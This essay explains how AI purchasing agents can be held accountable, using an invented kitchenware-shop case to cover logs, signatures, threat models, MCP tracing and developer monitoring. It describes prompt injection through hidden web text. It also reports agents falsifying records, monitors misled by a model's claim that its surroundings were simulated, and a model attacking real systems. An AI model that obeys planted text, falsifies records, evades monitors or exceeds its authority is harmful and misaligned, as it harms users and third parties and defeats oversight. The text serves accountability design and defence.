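# Accountability of AI agents to their developers and to the people they affect

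## Agents, records and the people who may call them to account

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, accounts or websites with little step-by-step human direction. If a shopkeeper asks one to keep the shelves full, it can search for sellers, compare prices, place orders and fill in forms without anyone approving each step. Its activity leaves records in the agent's own software log, in the order books and inboxes of the firms it deals with, and on the servers of the websites it visits. Often nobody watched the agent work, so these records are the main evidence when someone later asks what it did.

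Telemetry automatically sends that evidence, as activity records, to the company that built or runs the agent, so the company can check it. Other mechanisms can let customers, trading partners, auditors or the public check it for themselves. One example is a tamper-evident log, which makes later changes or deletions detectable. Which mechanisms a designer needs depends on who is accountable to whom.

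### Accountable to whom

The word "accountability" has no settled meaning. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. Several writers on AI have borrowed a definition from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union. Bovens treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a single official, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify what it did. The forum can question the explanation and judge the conduct, and the actor may then face consequences.

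Bovens insists that the actor must face the possibility of consequences, because otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen obtain redress for people without having the power to punish anyone. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Cranefield and Oren, drawing on research into public services, list what can follow a failure: correcting the error, punishing those responsible, paying compensation and changing procedures to prevent a repeat.

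Under this definition, transparency is not enough for accountability. A company that publishes every log its agents produce is transparent, but it is accountable only if a particular person or body can examine the logs and demand an answer. A claim that an agent is accountable is therefore incomplete unless it says to whom, which is Bovens's first question about any arrangement. Different forums want different information and judge it by different standards, which he calls the problem of many eyes. Forums in turn face the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it.

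In what follows, the actor is the organisation behind the agent, whatever explanations the agent can generate, because compensation, lost contracts and court orders fall on people and organisations. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, instead applies the forum definition directly to AI and concludes that too many of today's systems do not meet it, because the people they affect cannot question or sanction them. Cranefield and Oren want to design agents that give and demand accounts themselves, which may be useful between machines.

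Computer scientists sometimes use the word more narrowly. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines accountability as an auditor's ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility for violations. Auditability is the property of the system that makes this possible, and auditing is the process of doing it. Nian, Yuan and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, and it is hard to disagree. But a system can be auditable without being accountable, because an auditor may establish a violation beyond doubt and have no means of making anyone respond to it.

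### A purchasing agent and the people around it

In an invented case, a kitchenware shop subscribes to a purchasing agent. The developer is the company that made the agent. The operator, called the "deployer" in many laws, is a software firm that serves small retailers and runs the agent. The user is the shop, on whose instructions the agent acts.

On Monday morning the agent orders 40 boxes of preserving jars from a supplier for £480. In the afternoon it looks for a second source and finds the website of a glassmaker who has never heard of the shop. It submits the site's contact form, asking for trade prices and a call back, and gives a phone number from an out-of-date web page. The number now belongs to a retired man, who starts getting calls about jars.

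The supplier and the glassmaker are counterparties, people or firms that the agent deals with. The retired man is a bystander, because the agent's action affected him although he never dealt with it. All three and the shop are affected parties, because the agent may harm any of them. Of these, all but the shop are third parties. An auditor is an outside body that has access to check the agent or its developer.

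Suppose the shop now complains that it wanted 4 boxes. The supplier has already shipped 40 and needs to know whether the shop stands behind the order. Lawyers have long dealt with this kind of question. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) names the principal, the agent and the third party as the three players in agency law, and observes that once a deal exists the agent drops out, leaving the third party to deal with the principal. The third party therefore mainly needs to know who is vouching for the deal. The retired man, who made no deal, needs to find out that an agent was involved at all and whom to ask to stop the calls.

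*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) lists what each audience needs from a record. The table applies that list to the shop's agent.

| Party | In the example | What it needs from a record |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that made the agent | Detailed steps, errors and the state of the systems the agent worked in |
| Operator | The software firm | Current warning signs, and the status of problems that need a person |
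| User | The shop | A clear account of the actions that matter and of what it can still change |
| Counterparty or bystander | The supplier, the glassmaker, the retired man | The action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the responsible organisation and a route to correction |
| Auditor | An outside body with access | The origin of the records, permissions, policy versions and stored decisions |

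Public descriptions of agent systems serve the top of this table far better than the rest. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and governance texts. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring or traces of the agent's actions. Only one clearly showed a way for a person to challenge an action and obtain review, and it concerned the design of contestable AI in general, not a running agent. A single coder did most of the judging, the sample was chosen for its detail, and products may have complaint routes that their documentation omits. The count is evidence about how much outsiders can learn in advance, and the retired man can learn almost nothing.

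### Four questions about any record

Suppose the operator's log includes the entry "Monday 10:02, ordered 40 boxes of jars, £480, approved by shop manager." Anyone relying on this entry should ask separately whether the log is complete, whether the entry was true when the software wrote it, whether anyone has changed it since, and who may read it, because a good answer to one question doesn't help answer the others.

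Completeness means that every relevant action is in the record. If the log includes the order but not the form on the glassmaker's website, each entry may be correct and the log will still be misleading. Financial auditors treat completeness separately from whether recorded events happened. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, take this distinction from ISA 315, an international auditing standard. The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, makes the same distinction in its evidence standard, *AS 1105*. An auditor tests whether an entry is real by starting from the entry and looking for the event, but tests completeness by starting from a source outside the log, such as the supplier's order book, and looking for the matching entry.

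Gaps of this kind already occur. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the software that runs an agent's tools and usually writes its log. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, the records of 19 lacked tool calls for this reason or a similar one. Those records contained nothing false and no sign that calls were missing.

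A log can be unaltered and still have been false when it was written. For example, the manager might click "approve" for 4 boxes and the software might record approval for 40. Dai and colleagues tested whether a cryptographic seal would expose false entries like this. They gave a harness a seal over its own log, then made it omit the model's reply in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The seal verified in all 28 runs, because it could only show that the log had not changed since the harness wrote it.

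That narrower property is integrity. The term's meaning varies, which matters when reading vendors' claims. Ohio State University Libraries' *Trustworthy Electronic Records*, a guide for records managers, defines integrity as "complete and unaltered", which combines two of the four questions. For agents, it is useful to keep them separate because the usual techniques for detecting alteration do not detect omission. Zhao and colleagues give a teaching example in which an agent's signed log passes every check and contains three emails, but the mail gateway that carried them recorded four.

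How far a record can be trusted to be complete and true depends partly on who wrote it. If an operator's log and a supplier's order book both show 40 boxes, together they are much stronger evidence than either alone, provided that neither firm could write in the other's record. Current software rarely offers an equivalent. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Language models did the reading for the audit, but models from two vendors reached the same result.

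If the log contains no approval for the order, nobody may have approved it, or the software may never have stored approvals. Both *Auditable Agents* and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* say that an auditor should then call the question undecidable instead of reporting a violation.

Finally, even a sound record can be of no use to the people it concerns if they lack access to it. The operator may have a perfect log of the form submission while the retired man does not know the operator exists. Giving him the whole log would be a poor remedy, since it also contains the shop's prices and correspondence. Shi and DiFranzo suggest a different view for each audience, all tied to the same action identifier. The identifier would show that the short account the man receives and the full trace the developer reads concern the same event.

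### Hashes and signatures

A hash function is one of two cryptographic tools that recur in nearly every proposal for checking records. It turns any text or file into a short string of fixed length that works as a fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 function turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 beginning 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that produce the same output.

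Suppose the supplier stores the fingerprint of Monday's log entry. If the operator later changes 40 boxes to 4, the fingerprint of the edited entry will no longer match the stored one. This works only because the supplier holds the fingerprint. An operator that keeps both the log and the fingerprints can edit the entry and compute a new fingerprint for it.

A digital signature ties a text to the holder of a private key, which the signer keeps secret. The signer also has a public key, which it gives to everyone. In a miniature version of RSA, a common signature scheme, the supplier's public key might be the numbers 3 and 33 and its private key the number 7. The supplier hashes its order confirmation and, in this example, gets 4. To sign, it raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The shop checks it with the public key by raising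 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, the same as the hash. If someone had altered the confirmation so that it hashed to 5, the two would not match. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, so real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long.

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a record on a scale from none, through logs that only allow additions and logs whose entries are linked by hashes, to signed records. Signed records rank highest because a third party can verify them without relying on the system that produced them. The scale measures only integrity. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed that exact text, but the text may be false, and an operator that signs its own log can leave out an entry and sign the rest.

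### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes three ways to find out where, why, how and by whom agents are used: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Later work on agent records, including *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* and *Hearsay*, cites these proposals.

An agent identifier is a label on an agent's output that shows the recipient that an agent is involved, and possibly which one. It could be a line in the request header when an agent sends an order to the supplier's computer system. The designer has to decide which outputs carry the label, who can see it, and whether it identifies a specific agent or only shows that one is involved. Chan and colleagues would let it link to an "agent card" with details such as the agent's permissions, its test results and the names of its user and developer. The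 supplier could then refuse orders from agents without an identifier, and the glassmaker could trace the form to the operator. The retired man would still depend on the glassmaker to pass the information on.

In real-time monitoring, the operator or a firm whose service the agent uses runs automated checks on the agent while it acts. This suits clear rules, such as holding any order above a spending limit until the shop approves it. It does not require anyone to store data. Chan and colleagues count this as an advantage for business customers who want confidentiality, and some cloud providers already offered such customers terms without logging. But if a monitor misses a bad order, there may be no record to examine later.

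Activity logs store selected inputs and outputs of an agent for later investigation. The operator can see all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The supplier sees only the requests that reach its own system, though it may know more about what those requests led to. Both can keep logs, and they may need to keep them after the agent is no longer in use because some harms surface late. More detailed logs help investigators but also expose more about users. If agents take over much of what people do, a log of an agent's activity will be nearly a complete record of what its user does. Chan and colleagues therefore propose graded access, from summary statistics up to identifiable records that a party can obtain only by showing a compelling need. They also warn that governments or operators could use the same data for surveillance, and acknowledge that people harmed by agents may lack the power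 to act on what the records reveal.

Most of this assumes that an operator runs the agent for the shop. If the shop downloaded a model and ran the agent on its own computer, no software firm could attach identifiers or keep logs. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies that rent out computing power could step in, or that banks and online services could turn away agents without identifiers. They tested none of these measures and called for more study before anyone adopts them. They also note that an agent could avoid being turned away by imitating a human visitor. For example, it could fill in the glassmaker's form through an ordinary browser without an identifier.

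## Matching each threat to the party able to catch it

Even if the agent uses an ordinary browser without an identifier, the operator's log still includes its visit to the glassmaker's website. If the operator deletes that entry, the glassmaker's web server may hold the only trace. Whether a mechanism works depends on who caused the problem, so a designer should list the threats before choosing mechanisms.

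### Four questions for each threat

Designers of public logs already have a procedure for this, the Claimant Model. As transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* describes it, the designer writes down each claim that people will trust, who makes it, who believes it and acts on it, and who can verify it. Google TrustFabric's *The Claimant Model* applies this to a phone manufacturer's log of software updates, taking each kind of bad entry in turn. Only the manufacturer can recognise an update that it never issued, but an outside security firm could examine an update for malware. If the manufacturer never reads its log, forged updates can go unnoticed even though the log is public.

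For agents, a designer can ask four questions about each threat:

1. Who would see it first?
2. Who has a motive to hide it?
3. Who could alter the record?
4. Who could stop or repair the harm?

Good evidence is out of reach of anyone with a motive to hide the problem, and it gets to someone who can act.

Figures on human fraud and computer break-ins give a rough idea of who notices problems first. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study of 2,402 cases by ACFE, an association of fraud examiners, found that 55% of tips came from employees, 21% from customers and 11% from vendors. Tips were almost three times as likely to uncover a fraud as internal audit, the next most common method, according to CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*. The security firm Mandiant found that victims detected 52% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025 on their own, and were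 alerted to 34% by outsiders and 14% by the attackers. None of these cases is an agent failure, but an agent that works alone has few colleagues to report it, so customers and suppliers may matter even more.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) ranks evidence by the strongest adversary it can withstand. The agent's own report is weakest. A log that the provider controls is safe from the agent, but the operator or the provider can still rewrite it. An outside witness, an independent party that stores or countersigns summaries of the log, makes later rewriting detectable, but the provider could still fabricate an entry before logging it. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware or software about which code is running, can guard against this if the attested code itself produces the records. No evidence in the ranking would reveal that the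 attestation hardware had been compromised.

Finding the agent that caused a harm is not enough to find someone who can repair it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of which agent caused an outcome from that of who authorised it. An investigator may answer the first but not the second, for example because several people's agents share one account.

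### Eight threats

The user, in this case the shop, might misuse the agent by placing orders it plans to disown or by flooding a rival with fake enquiries. The supplier or the rival would notice first. The shop has a motive to hide the misuse, and the operator may have one too, since the shop pays its fees. The shop cannot alter the main log if the operator runs the agent, but if the shop runs it on its own computer, it can alter everything except the records of the firms the agent contacted. The operator can suspend the shop's account.

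**An attacker can hijack an agent** by planting instructions in a web page or message it reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's example, a supplier's note makes an agent suppress a warning about an invoice. The log may look routine, so the user or a counterparty is likely to be the first to notice, when they see an odd result. Because the attacker can alter any record the agent can write to, *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating agent failures, uses a component outside the agent to label the source of each piece of text. The operator can halt the agent, and the developer can make later versions harder to hijack.

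**An agent that misbehaves unprompted or falsifies its record.** There is no attacker to find, but the developer and the operator may both want to play the problem down. A counterparty or a monitor outside the agent is likely to notice the misbehavior first. *HANSARD* excludes agents' self-reports when it reconstructs causes. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by agents, treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary deterministic code to do the checking. *Right to History* (2026) proposes a log that protects its entries from an untrusted agent, but not from anyone with full administrative control of the machine, so an operator that gives its agent administrator rights would lose that protection. As with a hijacking, the operator can halt the agent and the developer can change it.

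**An operator might edit logs** to avoid paying a refund. The shop would notice only if it or someone else had kept a copy to compare against. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes deployers responsible for configuring tamper-evidence and log protection, which is reasonable when the agent is the suspect but not when the operator is. Customers can leave, and a court can order compensation.

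**The provider could secretly swap in a cheaper model to save money.** The provider is the company whose servers run the language model behind the agent, and it may also be the developer. The operator might notice worse results, but agents vary from run to run, so a swap is easy to miss. The provider also writes the record of which model answered. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to check what is loaded at run time, since a package can silently load a reduced set of rules under its usual name and version. If the operator discovers a swap, it can change providers.

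**A developer that overlooks or conceals harm.** Operators and affected people see the harm first, but each sees only their own case. The developer controls the telemetry that would show a pattern across cases, so it may be the only party able to see one. It is also often the only party able to fix the model, so outsiders have to persuade or compel it to act. Those who find a fault may not report it. In their numerical model, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume, without measuring, that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds, an outside firm paid by the audited company reports 90%, and an auditor appointed by a third party reports all of them.

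When an impostor poses as a known agent, the real operator may learn of it only when a supplier bills for an order the operator never placed. The impostor can invent its own records but cannot alter the supplier's. If it used a stolen credential, whoever issued that credential can revoke it. Impersonation is easier when agents share credentials. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) puts the share of organisations that run agents on shared API keys, the secret codes programs use to log in, at 45.6%.

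**Someone may abuse the collected data.** An employee of the operator might sell the shop's prices to a competitor. The shop may never find out, and the operator probably keeps the only list of who opened the file. A regulator can order deletion, but the competitor will still know the prices. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a study of agent identity in China, lists service operators who want to know who is behind an agent, applications that pool their records to unmask people, and third parties whom an agent has harmed. The retired man who keeps getting calls about jars is one of those third parties, and he needs the same link between agent and owner that a snoop would want.

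### What each mechanism catches

In the table, "catches" means the mechanism alone would normally expose the problem to someone other than the culprit. "Helps" means it supplies part of the evidence or works only in some cases. A receipt is a record of an agent's action, signed by the party that receives the action. The marks are judgements, and they assume that the operator runs the agent for the user, each mechanism works as intended and nobody colludes.

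| Threat | Developer telemetry | Attestation | Tamper-evident log | Receipts | Agent identifiers | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User misuses the agent | **Catches:** developer sees instructions and actions | **Misses:** approved software can follow a harmful instruction | **Helps:** preserves the instruction, if someone reads it | **Helps:** show what arrived, but not who wanted it | **Helps:** let counterparties trace or refuse the agent | **Helps:** a sample may miss one user |
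| Text hijacks the agent | **Helps:** the same text may turn up at several customers | **Misses:** the approved code is still running | **Helps:** preserves the text, if the log stores what the agent read | **Helps:** show the action, but not its cause | **Misses:** the agent's identifier is genuine | **Helps:** auditor can test the agent with planted text |
| Agent misbehaves or falsifies its record | **Helps:** if software outside the agent collects it | **Misses:** shows which code ran, not how it behaved | **Helps:** prevents unnoticed edits, but not false entries | **Catches:** counterparty's record contradicts the false one | **Helps:** show whom to contact | **Helps:** auditor can compare the record with outside sources |
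| Operator edits logs | **Helps:** developer may hold an unedited copy | **Helps:** can tie entries to approved software | **Catches:** edited log no longer matches the witness's copy | **Helps:** contradict edits to orders, but not to internal approvals | **Misses:** show who runs the agent, not what the log contained | **Helps:** if the auditor has a copy from elsewhere |
| Provider swaps the model | **Helps:** may show changed behaviour, unless the provider is the developer | **Catches:** the new model has a different fingerprint | **Misses:** preserves the provider's false label | **Misses:** counterparty sees the order, not the model | **Misses:** the label stays the same | **Helps:** repeated tests may reveal a change |
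| Developer overlooks or conceals harm | **Misses:** developer controls the evidence | **Misses:** contains nothing about harm | **Helps:** keeps evidence outside the developer's control | **Helps:** give affected firms evidence of their own | **Helps:** link separate complaints to one agent | **Catches:** if the auditor has access and may publish |
| Impostor poses as a known agent | **Helps:** contains no matching action by the real agent | **Helps:** different code fails the check, but an exact copy passes | **Helps:** shows that the real operator did not delete a matching order | **Helps:** show the owner any use of a stolen credential | **Catches:** impostor lacks the private key, unless it is stolen or shared | **Misses:** auditor examines the real agent |
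| Someone abuses the data | **Misses:** adds to the data at risk | **Helps:** can show that approved software handles the data | **Helps:** if it also records who read the data | **Misses:** add data, though encryption can hide the contents | **Misses:** make it easier to link activity to a person | **Helps:** auditor can review access, but gains access too |

On its own, each mechanism catches one threat, and none catches a hijacking or the abuse of data. This is partly because each relies on the honesty of a party who is the suspect in another row. Telemetry relies on the developer, and receipts rely on the counterparty. Evidence can also be genuine but irrelevant, as when attestation confirms that a hijacked agent is running approved code. Preventing the abuse of data, the threat in the last row, conflicts with catching the first seven, since most ways of catching those involve collecting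 more data that someone could abuse.

Even a better auditor still needs better records. Ghanem and Al-Bander model a regulator-appointed auditor who uses different technology from the audited agent but has only the provider's logs. Of the faults that the agent missed, this auditor finds and reports 85.9% of the injected instructions and all of the duplicate invoices, but none of the rewritten logs. The 85.9% depends on values that they chose, but the auditor would miss the rewritten logs whatever the values, because an ordinary log contains nothing that would reveal the rewriting.

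Timing also limits what each party can catch. Nian and colleagues point out that a check before deployment can cover code but not behaviour, and that an investigator who arrives afterwards cannot recreate evidence that nobody recorded.

### One wrong order, three suspects

On Thursday the shop's agent orders 500 boxes of jars for £6,000. The shop complains that it wanted 50. The operator's log contains "500 boxes, approved by shop manager", and the supplier's order book also shows 500. The agent evidently sent the order, but neither record proves that the manager approved it.

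Suppose first that the shop is at fault because its manager approved 500 and now regrets it. The best evidence is an approval that she signed with a key on her own phone. Under an early version of AP2's guidance for such disputes, the user's signature on the final order is the main evidence, even if the agent picked the wrong item. If she signed only limits in advance, the adjudicator compares them with the order. A signature for 500 would therefore count heavily against the shop, although AP2 leaves liability to the payment networks. A thief with her phone could produce the same signature, so the investigator would also check the login records. Under version 0.2, the merchant, like the agent, may be able to supply the signed approval, which makes it harder for the operator to lose it.

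Now suppose that the manager signed a limit of 50 boxes, and a price-comparison page contained hidden text telling agents to order 500. The log, the receipt and the attestation are genuine, and together they show that approved software ordered 500 boxes. Only a saved copy of the page as the agent read it would distinguish a hijacking from an ordinary mistake. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if a log's format omits one required field, a whole class of policies cannot be checked, however many events the log contains. The developer might find the same text in telemetry from other shops.

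If the supplier planted the text, its receipt is still accurate, but the supplier has a strong reason not to mention the page. Version 0.2 of AP2 requires merchants to check an order against the signed limits before completing it, so an honest supplier would have refused this order.

The third suspect is the operator. In this version, the manager approved 50, a software fault added a zero, and the operator later changed the approval in its log to 500. If a witness stored a checkpoint (a short signed summary of the log) before the change, the edited log will not match it. But if the software wrote "approved 500" from the start, the log will pass every check. The shop then needs its own copy of the approval for 50. Together with the supplier's receipt for 500, that copy shows that the number changed between the manager and the supplier, either in the agent or in the operator's software.

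It is also possible that nobody cheated. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. Because the agent checks its authority only at the start, it closes the deal above the new limit. An investigator would need to know when the limit changed and when the agent last checked it. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents seek confirmation before committing, and that marketplaces add a cooling-off period. If the supplier waited a day before shipping, the shop could cancel its order for the jars without having to prove that anyone was at fault.

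### Who would have to collude

Two parties acting together can defeat any of the six mechanisms, and sometimes one is enough. For example, the developer can suppress telemetry about its own failures without help. But if telemetry about an operator's misconduct goes straight to the developer, the operator needs the developer's cooperation to hide it.

A provider could defeat attestation by conspiring with the hardware maker. Conspiring with the developer might be easier if the developer publishes the fingerprints of approved models, because it could list the substitute model as approved and the check would pass.

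An operator that wants to rewrite a tamper-evident log needs the witness to replace its checkpoints. With more independent witnesses, more people have to agree to the rewrite.

An operator and a counterparty who collude can produce a signed receipt for something that never happened. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a receipt system that assumes at least one of the services an agent calls is honest. This assumption is safer when a transaction involves more independent services. A real purchase of jars might also leave receipts from a payment company and a carrier, so a lone receipt from the supplier would look suspicious. Some threats don't require collusion. Anyone who steals the supplier's signing key can forge its receipts. The company that stores the receipts can also act alone, for instance by returning only ten of twenty, each of which would pass every check. An agent leaves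 no receipts if it avoids services that issue them, which is easy in 2026 because, according to Figuera, no services have adopted the system.

An impostor can get past an identifier check with help from whoever issues the credentials, or from a real operator willing to lend its key. If several agents already share a key, any of them can pose as another. Even when every identifier is genuine, someone who controls several agents can blur responsibility by spreading an act over redundant agents, so that no single one appears to have been necessary. *HANSARD* calls this "attribution laundering."

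An auditor can collude with the company it audits, and Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the audited company pays for most third-party audits of algorithms. If the auditor uses an AI agent, that agent might covertly coordinate with the agent it audits. The two can also fail together without coordinating, because models from the same family tend to miss the same faults. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, a second agent from the same family catches 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed. An internal team then reports 60% of the faults caught, which is 5.9% of those the first agent missed. Under other plausible settings, that share ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%.

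Before counting how many parties would have to collude to falsify the records, a designer should check whether any of them belong to the same company. One company may be developer, operator and provider at once, and it then controls the telemetry, the log and the record of which model ran. Pairs of records are safest when they come from parties with opposing interests. In the dispute over the jars, the shop wants to cancel and the supplier wants to be paid, so they have little reason to collude on a false account.

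## Sending records to the developer

The developer who receives a record through telemetry may also have the most to lose if it reveals a fault, so telemetry lacks the protection that comes from opposing interests.

### From a request to a stored trace

Suppose the shop's manager types, "We're low on preserving jars, please order more." The operator's software adds standing instructions and a list of tools the agent may use, then sends everything to the language model, which in this example runs on the developer's servers. The model works through the problem in text (its "reasoning") and replies with a tool call, a structured request such as "place order: supplier 12, preserving jars, 4 boxes". The model cannot place the order itself, so the operator's software reads the request, contacts the supplier and passes the supplier's answer back to the model, which then writes a message to the manager.

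A trace records these steps and which step led to which. The operator and the developer each hold part of it.

| Step | What a trace can store | Does the operator have it? | Does the developer have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager makes a request | The request and the operator's instructions | Yes | Yes |
| The model decides what to do | Its reasoning and the tool call | The tool call, but perhaps only a summary of the reasoning | Yes |
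| The operator's software places the order | The order as sent, and the time | Yes | No |
| The supplier answers | The confirmation or error message | Yes | Once the software passes it to the model |
| The model reports back | The message to the manager | Yes | Yes |

The developer has so much of the trace because a model usually keeps no memory between calls, so the operator's software resends the conversation each time. But the developer sees only the order as the model wrote it. If a fault in the operator's software changes 4 boxes to 40, the developer's copy will still show 4, and the first sign of the error will be the supplier's confirmation. The developer also won't see the manager click "approve" unless the software includes the approval in what it sends to the model. If a cloud company hosts the model, the records may stay with that company and never reach the developer.

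How long each copy lasts depends on contracts, product settings and sometimes the law. A designer should base the period on how late problems come to light. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, discovered that one of them had broken into other organisations' systems in January. If the company had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, it would not have had the January ones to search.

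### The logging gap in the Model Context Protocol

The developer cannot see what the agent does on another firm's system. Many agents act on these systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Programmers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

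In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (September 2026), the software engineer Kapil Duraphe argued that MCP now gives companies better control over what agents may access but has no built-in standard for tracing or logging. After an incident, a company may therefore be unable to find out what an agent did and who authorised it.

He is right about logging, but tracing has improved. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, the protocol's July 2026 version standardizes the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier. When the operator's software calls the supplier's server, it can attach this identifier, a long random number, which the server can add to its own records and pass on to any system it calls. If all of them report to one database that supports OpenTelemetry, a free standard for traces, the steps appear there as a single tree.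 If the operator and the supplier keep separate databases, they can still look up the same number when they compare records. But nobody signs the number, so any system along the way could change or drop it. Standard field names also don't settle which events each firm must record, how long it must keep the records or who may read them.

That version also changes how approvals work. When a server needs confirmation of an action, the agent's software now collects the answer and repeats the original call with the answer attached. The supplier's server can store the approval with the order, but its only evidence that a person gave the approval is the software's report.

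The same release deprecated MCP's logging feature. The feature will keep working for at least a year, but the maintainers now direct programmers to OpenTelemetry or, for programs on the same machine, to standard error output. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, explains that the old feature only carried log messages from a server to the agent's software. Auditors therefore lose little. A post on the foundation's site praises the change for narrowing what MCP is responsible for.

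Work on audit trails is still unfinished. In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol maintainers listed them among the problems companies were running into, and expected optional extensions to solve most of these problems. The five priorities in their August roadmap include agent identity but not audit trails. An operator that wants a full trace still has to arrange it with each supplier.

### How a flag gets to a person

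Nobody can read every trace, so automated classifiers screen them first. Some do this while the agent is running. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that checks for models trying to escape a test environment. If it detects an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a different classifier checks each proposed action that no rule already allows. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may try something else. After three blocks in a row, the software prompts the user to decide whether to proceed. The escape classifier alerts someone who answers to the developer or the tester, and auto mode alerts the user, but neither alerts the company whose server the agent is attacking.

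Other monitors read transcripts after the run. Anthropic tested several monitors on three incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during security exercises. Auto mode would have refused 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an internal research model's. Anthropic thinks the last figure is low because that run looked like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier's instructions permitted.

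The offline monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning helped in the research model's case, because the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written that it had caused harm. A designer should therefore store the reasoning but run the monitor both with and without it.

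### The case for answering to the developer

A developer can see patterns that no customer could. Suppose that hidden text on a price-comparison page hijacks one run in a thousand. A shop whose agent runs 20 times a month would encounter the problem about once in four years and would probably take it for a glitch. A developer that receives records of a million runs a month would have about a thousand examples in that time.

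The developer can also use the transcript to experiment on the model. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from different points in its transcript, after editing the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. This result, which a log alone could not have provided, counted against the simple explanation that the model had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated.

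The investigators then looked for causes in training and found no single one, but they concluded that an earlier decision had probably contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises meant to teach the model to respect limits, such as impossible tasks that reward it for giving up. It released the version without them, which employees had found much more usable. Researchers later scored models from 1 (best) to 10 on how far they twisted evidence to justify their actions. A version with more of these exercises had a median score of 2, against 4 for the released model. Customers could not have traced the fault to that decision or corrected it themselves.

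A developer that runs its own model can withdraw it from every customer at once. It also usually has more money than a small operator, so it is better able to pay damages if a court holds it liable. Possible liability gives it a reason to fix faults, but also to keep quiet about them.

These arguments are most persuasive when the model is at fault. In a dispute over whether the shop's manager approved 4 boxes or 40, the developer may know less than the operator.

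### Whose instructions come first

Anyone who reads a trace needs a standard for judging the agent's conduct, and Anthropic and OpenAI both publish theirs. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) sets out how Claude should behave. Anthropic's summary of the document names three "principals", the parties on whose behalf Claude acts: Anthropic, the operators that build on its models, and users. The chapter on principals, which also circulates online as *Understanding Principals*, gives Anthropic the highest authority because of its role in creating and training Claude. Third parties are not principals, but Claude should still give weight to their interests.

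In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany reads the constitution as generally ranking Anthropic's own interests above those of operators and users. He credits the company with saying so openly, but finds the section on its more specific guidelines brief and abstract.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, "developers" direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. The Spec's "developers" are businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, such as the software firm that runs the shop's agent. When instructions conflict, those from the higher authority prevail, and OpenAI has some hard rules that neither developers nor users can override.

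Under the revised Spec, the model should consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions for third parties and the circumstances of those affected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the order of authority essentially unchanged from the previous version. However, users can now override the duty to control and communicate side effects, which previously only OpenAI could change. Mowshowitz regrets this, though it may make little practical difference. Under another new rule, the model should treat side effects as real even if the task looks like a simulation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. This rule addresses the kind of reasoning seen in Mythos 5.

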